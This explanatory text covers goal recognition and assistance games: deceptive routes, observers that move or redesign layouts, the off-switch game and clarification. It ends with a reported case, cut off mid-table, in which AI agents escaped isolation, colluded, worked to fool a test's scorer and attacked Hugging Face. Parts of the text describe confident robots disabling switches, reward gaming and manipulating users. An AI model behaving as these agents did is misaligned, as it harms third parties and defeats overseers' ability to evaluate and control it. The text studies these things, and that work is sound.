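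It helps if the final probabilities reflect doubts about the assumptions. If it is uncertain whether the wall on the grid exists, a recogniser can do the calculation with and without it and average the results. With equal weight on the two maps, C gets 0.49 and B 0.45, which are close enough to be a good reason to wait for another step. A designer can also check the probabilities against recorded journeys with known goals. About nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. But if the recordings contain nobody who was lost, mistaken or going somewhere new, the recogniser can pass this check and still be badly overconfident about the first person who is.

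## What if the actor hides its goal, or the observer can act?

The mistakes described so far happen by accident, but an actor that knows about the recogniser can also cause them on purpose by taking a route that makes a false goal look likely. The recogniser can also move to get a better view, and its designer can sometimes rearrange the surroundings so that the actor's goal becomes clear earlier. A cooperative actor can help by choosing movements that are easy to interpret.

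### Hiding a destination

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina describe a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an enemy waits to learn where to send an assassin. The convoy needs a route that hides its destination for as long as possible. Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if some other goal is then at least as probable as the real one, and truthful otherwise. After the last deceptive step, the recogniser ranks the real goal first until the actor arrives.

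Suppose a courier carrying cash has to cross an empty square. The far wall is 40 metres away and has two doors, one 30 metres to the left of the point straight ahead and the other 30 metres to the right, so the courier is 50 metres from each. She is going to the right-hand door, and a thief who uses extra-cost scoring is watching her.

| Route | Length | Distance walked before the right-hand door takes the lead |
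|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right-hand door | 50 m | 0 m |
| Straight ahead to the wall, then right | 70 m | 40 m |
| To the left-hand door, then back along the wall | 110 m | 80 m |

Going to the wrong door first fools the thief for longest, but it doesn't get the courier any closer to her goal unrecognised. On both detours, the right-hand door takes the lead when she has 30 metres left. Against this kind of recogniser, no route can do better. Let *d* be the cost of travelling between the real goal *G* and a false goal *F*, and let *r* be the cost of reaching *G* from the tipping point on the shortest path between them. The two goals tie there, so their extra costs are equal. The path so far cancels out, which leaves

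r − c(G) = (d − r) − c(F), and so r = (d + c(G) − c(F)) / 2.

For the courier, this is (60 + 50 − 50) / 2 = 30 metres. If there are several false goals, the limit is the smallest *r*, which Masters and Sardina call the radius of maximum probability. At 1.5 metres a second, the courier needs 20 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, so concealment fails if the thief can reach the door in that time.

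Masters and Sardina tested four kinds of route on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three false goals added. The last two columns show how many paths were deceptive at two points on the stretch outside the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Through the tipping point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
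| Cheapest route without truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Through a false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the goal all the way to the radius made the journey only 15% longer. Finding such a route took about 7,000 times as long as finding a shortest path, because the program worked out the goal probabilities as it searched. An actor that knows the map could compute them beforehand.

### Recognisers that expect tricks

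These routes work against a recogniser that doesn't expect deception. Wasted effort is one sign of deception, but the usual formula handles it badly. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give the example of an actor that keeps walking in a loop back to the same square. With β = 0.1, the probability that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula gave the leading goal rose from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.48 on the tenth, even though the behaviour was making less sense.

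They address this by calculating β from the actor's behaviour, using a ratio from Vered and Kaminka. For each goal, the ratio divides the lowest cost of any plan by the lowest cost of a plan consistent with the observations. *R*, the highest of these ratios, is 1 if the actor has headed efficiently for at least one goal, and falls as the actor takes actions that are inefficient for every goal. In their examples, β = *R*². With this β, the probability of the looping actor's leading goal fell from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.34 on the tenth, when the three goals were almost equally likely.

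Suppose the thief uses this method and measures distance in tens of metres. The courier has gone to the left-hand door, turned back and walked 10 metres past the middle of the wall. With β = 1, the right-hand door gets a probability of 0.88. But her journey will now be at least 110 metres long instead of 50, so *R* is 0.45, β is 0.21 and the probability is only 0.60. The thief becomes suspicious only after being fooled. When the courier was halfway to the left-hand door, *R* was still 1, and the method gave that door a probability of 0.92, the same as the ordinary formula. Until the actor turns away from the false goal, a false start looks the same as an honest, direct journey there. People who are lost or drunk can also produce low values of *R*.

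A recogniser that meets the same actor repeatedly can learn how it deceives. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 trips on grids with five possible destinations. The recogniser guessed the destination after seeing about half of each trip, then learned the true one and adjusted its neural network. An actor with a largely fixed deceptive style did well at first but soon became predictable. Cao and colleagues' own method changes its routes after each trip and tries to anticipate how the recogniser will learn. Throughout the trips, the recogniser assigned the true goal a lower probability under this method than under the others tested, though the paths were slightly longer. When simulated pirates chased the actor, they caught it more often as the recogniser learned, whatever method the actor used, but the capture rate rose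 most slowly with this one. The actor had the advantage of being told the recogniser's guess after every trip.

People can be easier to deceive than these programs. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, argue that the radius limits only an observer who attends to everything and remembers it. They took Ramírez and Geffner's walker and used the probabilities after each step as the priors for the next, which they consider closer to how people reason. D then remained more probable than E, the true destination, even after the walker had reached E, because each new calculation counts the early steps again. On the other hand, a person would probably dismiss the left-hand door as soon as the courier walked past it, while the thief's formula favours it for another 30 metres.

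In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed 30 people videos of simulated agents and asked them to press a button when they became suspicious. One deceptive agent went halfway to a dangerous goal, detoured to a random place, and repeated this until it came within a certain radius of that goal. Deceptive and ambiguous behaviour often delayed suspicion, even when the agent came close to the dangerous goal. Loitering near that goal kept people suspicious the longest.

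### Going to look

A recogniser that can move may identify the actor's goal sooner. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) describe a household robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food and open whichever of two doors a person is about to use. It can't see the person from every room, so it has to decide when watching is worth the delay to its other work.

Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, consider a simpler case, in which the recogniser has no other work. It sees only the area in front of it and doesn't know where the actor started. It therefore keeps a probability for every combination of the actor's position *s* and goal *g*, and updates all of them at each time step:

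P(s, g) ∝ P(o | s, u) · Σ P(s | s′, g) · P_old(s′, g).

The sum, taken over every previous position *s′*, predicts where an actor with goal *g* would be by now. P(o | s, u) is the probability of the recogniser's observation *o*, given the actor's position *s* and the recogniser's own position *u*. If the recogniser sees the actor, only combinations with that position remain possible. If it sees an empty area, it rules out the positions there, and goals that would have brought the actor there become less likely.

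Suppose the warehouse worker is equally likely to be going to the packing tables or the loading bay. Nine in ten workers going to the tables pass through a certain doorway, and nobody going to the bay does. If the robot watches the doorway until she should have passed and doesn't see her, the probability that she's going to the tables falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09. A method that uses only sightings would leave it at 0.5. Watching a corridor that everyone uses would be pointless, because seeing her there wouldn't favour either goal.

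Zhang and colleagues compare places to look by adding up the squares of the goal probabilities. The total is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. Watching the doorway should raise it to 0.91 on average, while watching the corridor leaves it at 0.5. Because each move affects what the recogniser can see later, the recogniser uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and observations and picks the move with the best average result.

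They tested this on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares with obstacles and three candidate goals. The recogniser could cross the obstacles, but they blocked its view, which covered at most 5 by 5 squares. The actor chose its path based on hidden costs, so the path often looked inefficient. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the recogniser gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end. "Near" and "far" describe how far apart the actor and the recogniser started.

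| Movement | Inference | Small grid, near | Small grid, far | Large grid, near | Large grid, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sightings only | 24 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| Finds the actor and follows it | Sightings only | 66 | 34 | 54 | 16 |
| Towards the actor's likeliest position | Joint probabilities | 82 | 68 | 80 | 60 |
| Tree search | Joint probabilities | 82 | 66 | 86 | 30 |

The random version looks worse than guessing partly because it gives each goal a one-in-three chance until it sees the actor, and that counts as a failure. Following the actor is a fairer comparison. When the researchers gave both inference methods the same observations, the joint probabilities also did better in every condition, so the gain doesn't come only from better movement.

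Tree search also recognised goals earlier when the actor was near. On the small grid, it settled on the true goal with 39% of the journey left on average, counting failures as zero, compared with 26% for following and 12% for random movement. But heading for the actor's most likely position often worked as well, and it worked much better on the large grid when the actor was far away. There, tree search looked only about four steps ahead, which was often too few for the observer to see the actor.

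### Changing the map

Goal recognition design changes the surroundings so that any actor's goal becomes clear sooner. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas measure a layout by its worst-case distinctiveness (lower is better), which is the longest run of steps that an actor following an optimal plan can take before its goal becomes clear.

In the same open grid, limited to 5 by 5 squares, the start is at (0,0) and the goals are A at (4,0), B at (4,4) and C at (0,4). An actor bound for B can first walk four steps east along the bottom row, which is also the shortest path to A. Its fifth step, to the north, shows that it is going to B. By symmetry, it can instead share its first four steps with the shortest path to C. Shortest paths to two different goals can share at most their first four steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

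Blocking one square can make this worse. If (2,0) is blocked, an actor bound for A has to go around it, and its shortest path now takes six steps. It can go one step east, one north and three east to (4,1). These five steps also lie on a shortest path to B, so the worst-case distinctiveness rises to 5. Blocking (4,1) instead makes an actor bound for B leave the bottom row a step earlier, which cuts its overlap with A to three steps. But its overlap with C is still four steps, so (1,4) must also be blocked to reduce the worst case to 3.

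Removing moves can achieve more than blocking squares. Suppose one railing separates the last three squares of the bottom row from the row above, and another separates the last three squares of the left-hand column from the column beside it. An actor bound for B now has to turn off after its first step, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1. The shortest paths to all three goals are as long as before.

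Some layouts need only one change. In Keren and colleagues' example, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to domestic gates on one side or international gates on the other. They can take four steps straight ahead before they have to turn and reveal their goal. A fountain just inside the entrance makes them turn at once, which reduces the worst case from four unrevealing steps to zero without lengthening either journey. If the cameras don't cover the whole hall, a passenger may still take one step before their goal is recognised, but an extra sensor prevents this.

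Design saves the recogniser work at run time, but somebody has to find and pay for the changes, and everyone who uses the environment has to live with them. The number of combinations of changes grows quickly, so planners for this problem focus on changes that disrupt the current worst case.

### Moving so that others understand

Worst-case distinctiveness assumes the actor takes the efficient route that helps the observer least. An actor bound for B on the open grid could instead go one step east and then one north, which rules out A and C after two steps without lengthening the route. Researchers call movement legible if it lets an observer infer the goal early. They call it predictable if an observer who already knew the goal would expect it, which usually means it is efficient. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two can conflict.

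If the courier wanted a guard to know which door to open, she could exaggerate. The table shows the probability that her goal is the right-hand door after her first 10 metres, again with β = 1 per ten metres and assuming she then walks straight to the door.

| First 10 metres | Probability of the right-hand door | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the door | 0.69 | 50.0 m |
| A little further to the right | 0.74 | 50.5 m |
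| Parallel to the wall | 0.77 | 54.7 m |

The slight bend adds half a metre to the path and brings most of the benefit. Stronger exaggeration can also confuse observers. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerating a robot's movement helped people with no experience of robots to recognise its goal, but beyond a certain limit they became less confident about what the robot was doing.

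*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested the idea on people who shared control of a robot with a program that inferred their goal and helped them reach it. When the program moved legibly, rather than just efficiently, people could see sooner that it had inferred their goal correctly, and they let it take over. This reduced their effort by 27% with a real robot and by 47% in simulation. Moving legibly sometimes meant starting slightly off the direct path, but the reduced effort probably justifies this for people with motor impairments, who tire easily.

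The information a robot should reveal depends on the situation. Someone meeting a robot in a hallway may care more about which side it will pass on than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares signaling the passing side with signaling the destination, and reports that the effect also depends on whether the person is distracted.

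### When the actor knows

Legible movement is the easiest of these remedies to abuse, because it relies on the actor's honesty. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that researchers often treat hiding a goal as the direct inverse of showing it. The courier could bend to the left as easily as to the right. Anyone who knows how the recogniser interprets movement, whether a thief or an AI system under test, can mislead it.

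Active recognition can also fail against an informed actor, and it may do more harm than not looking. Suppose the warehouse worker knows that the robot watches the doorway and takes another way to the packing tables. The robot sees nobody in the doorway and lowers the probability of her true goal to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues assume that the actor is unaware of the recogniser, and leave actors that react to it for later work. Keren and colleagues describe recognisers that also ask the actor questions, or change something nearby to provoke a revealing reaction. An actor that notices the test can presumably fake its response. The robot could vary where it looks to make its view harder to avoid, but it would then spend less time watching the most informative place.

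Changes to the map remain more effective, because an actor that knows about a railing still has to walk round it. On the open grid, an actor bound for B could go to A first without lengthening its journey. With the railings in place, it would have to come back from A to (1,0), adding six steps to its journey. The fountain in the airport is a weaker obstacle. A passenger bound for the domestic gates can hide the true destination by walking to the international ones first, which adds four steps. Keren and colleagues say that preventing this would require a longer barrier.

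A clear layout can even help an actor that is willing to take a longer route, because, as Masters and Sardina point out, it lets a false trail start earlier. On the grid with railings, a recogniser that expects shortest paths is convinced after two steps along the bottom row that the actor is going to A. A thief who wants the guards to go to A may consider that worth six extra steps.

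## What follows for machines that serve people?

A person who wants help usually has no reason to hide a goal, so a machine that serves people has an easier task than one that guards against thieves. But it can recognise the right goal and still do the wrong thing. Suppose Alice's flatmate Ben takes out eggs, a whisk and a pan. The robot correctly infers that he wants an omelette, and makes one with cow's milk. Ben avoids dairy, but nothing he has done this morning shows it. The robot recognised the goal of this one task but missed part of Ben's objective, avoiding dairy, which also applies to his coffee and cereal.

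*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on cooking tasks like this one. A simulated user asked for a dish but had further preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, which the assistant had to infer or ask about. The best assistant satisfied only 59% of these preferences, even though it knew the dish from the start. More observation would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants. A machine that serves people therefore has to act while still somewhat unsure of what they want.

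### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this doubt part of the problem. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here *s* is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. It cannot get much reward without learning θ, so nobody has to program it separately to learn.

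The game corrects two flaws in the simpler plan of inferring a person's reward function and giving it to the robot. First, someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee, but a robot given the same reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot is rewarded when the person gets the coffee. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but acting that way can be a poor way to teach the robot.

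Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

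### A reason to leave the switch alone

The same doubt can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, is unknown. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

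Suppose the warehouse robot could move the packing tables closer to the door, and it is 80% sure that the worker would like this. The move is worth 5 if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, so acting at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to her, and she always decides correctly, she allows the move when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average. The robot does better with a working off switch because the worker has information that the robot lacks.

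In general, when the person never makes a mistake, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] },

where E stands for the average. In the example, this is the smaller of 4 and 2. It can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. It is zero if the robot is certain.

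### When the reason fades

The table extends the example to other levels of confidence and to a worker who makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Switching itself off is always worth 0 to the robot.

| Robot's probability that the move is good | Act at once | Defer, worker never errs | Defer, worker errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
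| 95% | 4.25 | 4.75 | 4.23 |
| 99% | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

If the worker never makes mistakes, the advantage shrinks from 2 to 0.1 as the robot's confidence rises from 80% to 99%, so even a slight delay could outweigh it. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring her once it is about 95% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

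Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. *C* is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgement. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random.

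A robot's reason to defer to a person should sometimes fade. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a wrong model also becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that its moves are good when only 80% of them are, it will act at once and gain 2 on average, whereas deferring to the error-prone worker would have gained 3.4. A designer can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because an under-confident robot is less useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

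The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about confidence in a version where the person first communicates a preference. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch enabled only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

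A person can fail to correct a robot that misreads her goal even if she makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The person wants the other shape, which needs a block at the side next, so she puts one there. A robot that expects her to act as if she were building alone calculates that she would do this half the time if she wanted the L and always if she wanted the other shape. If it gave her shape a probability of 0.3 beforehand, it now gives it 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. It still considers the L more likely, so it completes the L by putting a block on top. Putting her block on top would also have led to an L. She cannot prevent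 the L whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their moves knowing that it will use those moves to infer their goal. Someone who wanted an L would then put the block on top, which fits no other shape, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. It identifies the goal in a single step in games where each goal has an action that can single it out. Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends on people trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do. That helps the person in their example, but someone who wanted an L and carelessly started at the side would get the wrong shape.

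### What it costs to compute

To play an assistance game perfectly, the machine has to consider both what each action would achieve and what it would learn from the person's response. Planning for two cooperating agents that each have private information is, in general, even harder than classical planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier than this general case because θ is the only private information. A single imaginary coordinator could plan for both players while tracking the machine's probabilities for θ.

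At each step, however, the coordinator has to choose an instruction for every possible θ, such as "if she wants coffee, she takes the mug". With four actions and 20 possible values of θ, there are 4²⁰ sets of instructions, or about a trillion. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this exponential growth without losing the best solution. Their method let them solve larger games, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say the remaining planning is still intractable to do while a robot is running.

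The problem remains hard even with repeated interaction. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who learn to coordinate over many short rounds. With their efficient method, the two eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, assuming the truth of a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. Like the earlier hardness results, this describes the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in practice.

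### Helping to build a house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that an imperfect solution to an assistance game can still be useful when there are very many possible goals. In their game, based on Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. The person can see the plan of the house, but the assistant can't. They both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

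A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated inferring the goal from choosing what to do. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also picks out promising actions and estimates how well things will go from there. A tree search then uses these predictions to choose an action. With ten types of block and 1,100 positions, the network needs 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of all the possible houses.

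The table shows how much each assistant helped a simulated person.

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Then trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, so when it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the excess.

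Training the assistant required a simulated person, and the usual assumption that people behave near-optimally worked badly. Simulated people trained only to earn reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these simulated people did worst when paired with other models of a person. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of recordings from five real players, and finished 44% in the same time. The model of the person made a large difference here to how much the assistant could help, whereas an inaccurate β may do little harm when a recogniser has to choose between two doors.

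These results are good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's activity. They are weaker evidence that it can infer objectives, because θ was the plan of one house and the person could see it throughout. A real client may not know what they want until they see the walls. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

### Combining words with actions

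People also talk to their helpers, often vaguely. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but the helper can infer from the plates that three of each are needed.

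Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has planned for both of them and mentions part of the assistant's share of the plan. For each goal *g*, it computes

P(g | actions, words) ∝ P(g) · P(actions | g) · P(words | g).

For each possible goal, a planner estimates the probability of the person's actions, much as in inverse planning. For the person's words, CLIPS works out what someone with that goal might ask for, and a language model estimates how likely they would be to phrase it that way. CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the calculation because an assistant that had not yet moved might otherwise infer from its own inactivity that the person needed no help.

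The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal. In the puzzles, the person wanted one of four gems behind locked doors.

| Method | Puzzles with keys and doors | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, an early language model that can read images | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

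CLIPS's judgments also had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the 100 people who judged the puzzles. It then chose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, which can be a good choice even when the goal is unclear. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, CLIPS chose the door that led to both of the likely gems.

The method considers every goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say stops working when there are too many goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to propose goals during a conversation and revise them as the user's wishes change. In three kinds of task, this approach matched users' preferences better than relying on the conversation alone.

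### Act, wait or ask

A machine that is unsure of a person's goal can act on its best guess, wait for another observation or ask. It can compare these options by their expected value. Suppose Alice's robot is 70% sure that she wants coffee rather than juice. The right help has a value of 10 to her and the wrong help has a value of -10. Asking gets a clear answer but interrupts her, which subtracts 2. Waiting for her next move subtracts 1 and has a 60% chance of showing which drink she wants. If it doesn't, the robot acts on its original guess.

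| Situation | Act | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure | 4.0 | 6.6 | **8.0** |
| 95% sure | **9.0** | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 70% sure, and Alice is on the phone, so a question costs 4 | 4.0 | **6.6** | 6.0 |
| 70% sure, and Alice can easily correct a mistake | **9.1** | 8.6 | 8.0 |

In the last row, Alice corrects a mistake immediately and the robot then helps as she wanted, so a wrong first guess is still worth 7. No single level of confidence is right for all four situations. The robot can also wait only if it will still have time to respond.

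Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant called REVOIR that makes this comparison between acting and asking. It uses a language model to generate several things the user might mean and estimate how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's effort. An assistant that asks questions only to reduce its uncertainty may ask about things that make no difference to what it does next.

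In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. An assistant trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, it relied more on corrections when users could give them, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

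More reasoning did not have the same effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when the researchers raised its reasoning effort above the low setting. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to its first interpretation of the question.

Language models simulated all the users in these tests. With real people, the costs in the calculation may be the hardest part to get right. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of the one that would follow.

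### The same ability, used against people

Knowing what someone wants makes it easier to help them and also easier to get in their way. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, express the difference as the sign of one number. An agent that cares about another's success has the reward

ρ · E[the other agent's reward] − the cost of its own action.

The agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if it is negative. Both require the same model of what the other agent wants and how it will plan. In the study's animations, a large figure sometimes pushed a boulder out of a small figure's way and sometimes blocked its path. Twenty people judged what the large figure was trying to do, and the model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A warehouse robot that can predict a worker's route well enough to clear it can also use that prediction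 to block it.

A machine meant to help someone can end up hindering them without anyone intending it. While trying to get the standard method to work in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, instead of for everything it and the person built. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks and then placing them itself.

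Manipulation is harder to rule out. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that assistants trained on people's ratings can benefit from misleading the people who rate them. An assistance game removes this incentive by basing the reward on what the person really wants. But neither of two versions of the game includes an assistant that can change what the person wants. In the original, θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it vary between rounds, but they fix the whole sequence before play begins. Suppose a robot makes good coffee 60% of the time and good juice 95% of the time. If it is rewarded for satisfying whatever Alice wants when she drinks, it has a reason to persuade her to want juice.

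The company that provides the assistant may not share the person's reward either. A shopping assistant could infer that a customer has to be home by six and use this to show her the slower, cheaper delivery option last. The better it understands her objective, the more precisely it can predict what she will tolerate. Asking her questions doesn't protect her, because her answers improve the same model of her.

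Surveillance needs even less cooperation, since keyhole recognition works on people who don't know anyone is watching. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) suggests that an assistant could highlight the information on a display that is relevant to the user's goal. To do this, it has to track what the user is doing, and an employer could use the same information to find out who is applying for other jobs. The warehouse robot that learned which patch of floor a worker avoids could just as easily learn who she stops to talk to.

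A wrong inference can also harm people, especially if the goal is rare. Suppose one of 1,000 workers is planning a theft, and a recogniser flags 95% of thieves and 5% of everyone else. It will flag about 50 honest workers and probably the thief, so about 98% of the people it flags are innocent. Those workers can't correct the mistake if they never learn that the system flagged them, whereas Alice can complain when a robot fetches her the wrong breakfast.

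## Can the goals of AI systems be inferred from what they do?

So far, the actors have been people, or programs that pursue one goal from a short list. The goals of a capable AI system working on a long task are harder to infer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing language models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent, meaning one run of a model that can use a computer, had to get past a target program's protection through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

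In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and lacked most of what goal recognition relies on.

The observers had no list of candidate goals. An agent that breaks into a company might want the company's data, its computing power, a better score on a test or another agent's approval, and the true goal might be something no observer would think of.

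They had no trusted model of how the agents planned either. Cost-based recognition assumes that an actor prefers efficient plans for its own goal. Yet one agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its own run because this would give the others useful information. A recogniser built to assume that each agent pursues its own score would treat this as a gross mistake. Other agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something interesting, and nobody can compute the most efficient plan for a goal that vague.

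Finally, the agents produced more text than people could read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. If each had 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. The agents' behavior also changed quickly. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day.

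### Two explanations of one attack

The agents hoped to find records of other agents' runs in Hugging Face's private data. These records might contain solutions to copy, or clues to how the automated scorer decided whether an agent had passed. The break-in was a landmark for both goals, so the investigators could not tell from the break-in alone which one the agents had.

What the agents already knew was more informative. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out the correct flag for any of their tasks. They could have submitted it and stopped if they had thought the right answer was enough. They carried on because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had got it the wrong way. To fool the scorer, they needed to know how it worked. Many were also already confident that their task was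 impossible, which was true of an estimated 30–40% of the targets, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

The history of the attack supports this explanation. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the agents' joint activity went into projects to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of them. An agent that had coordinated much of this work lost interest in Hugging Face when the site seemed to offer no way to tamper with the test. Activity fell on 12 July, partly because the agents lacked useful clues. But many runs also ended abruptly that day, so the fall is weak evidence for the explanation.

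The agents had also written down their reasoning. The investigators used an AI model to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive expressed on joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
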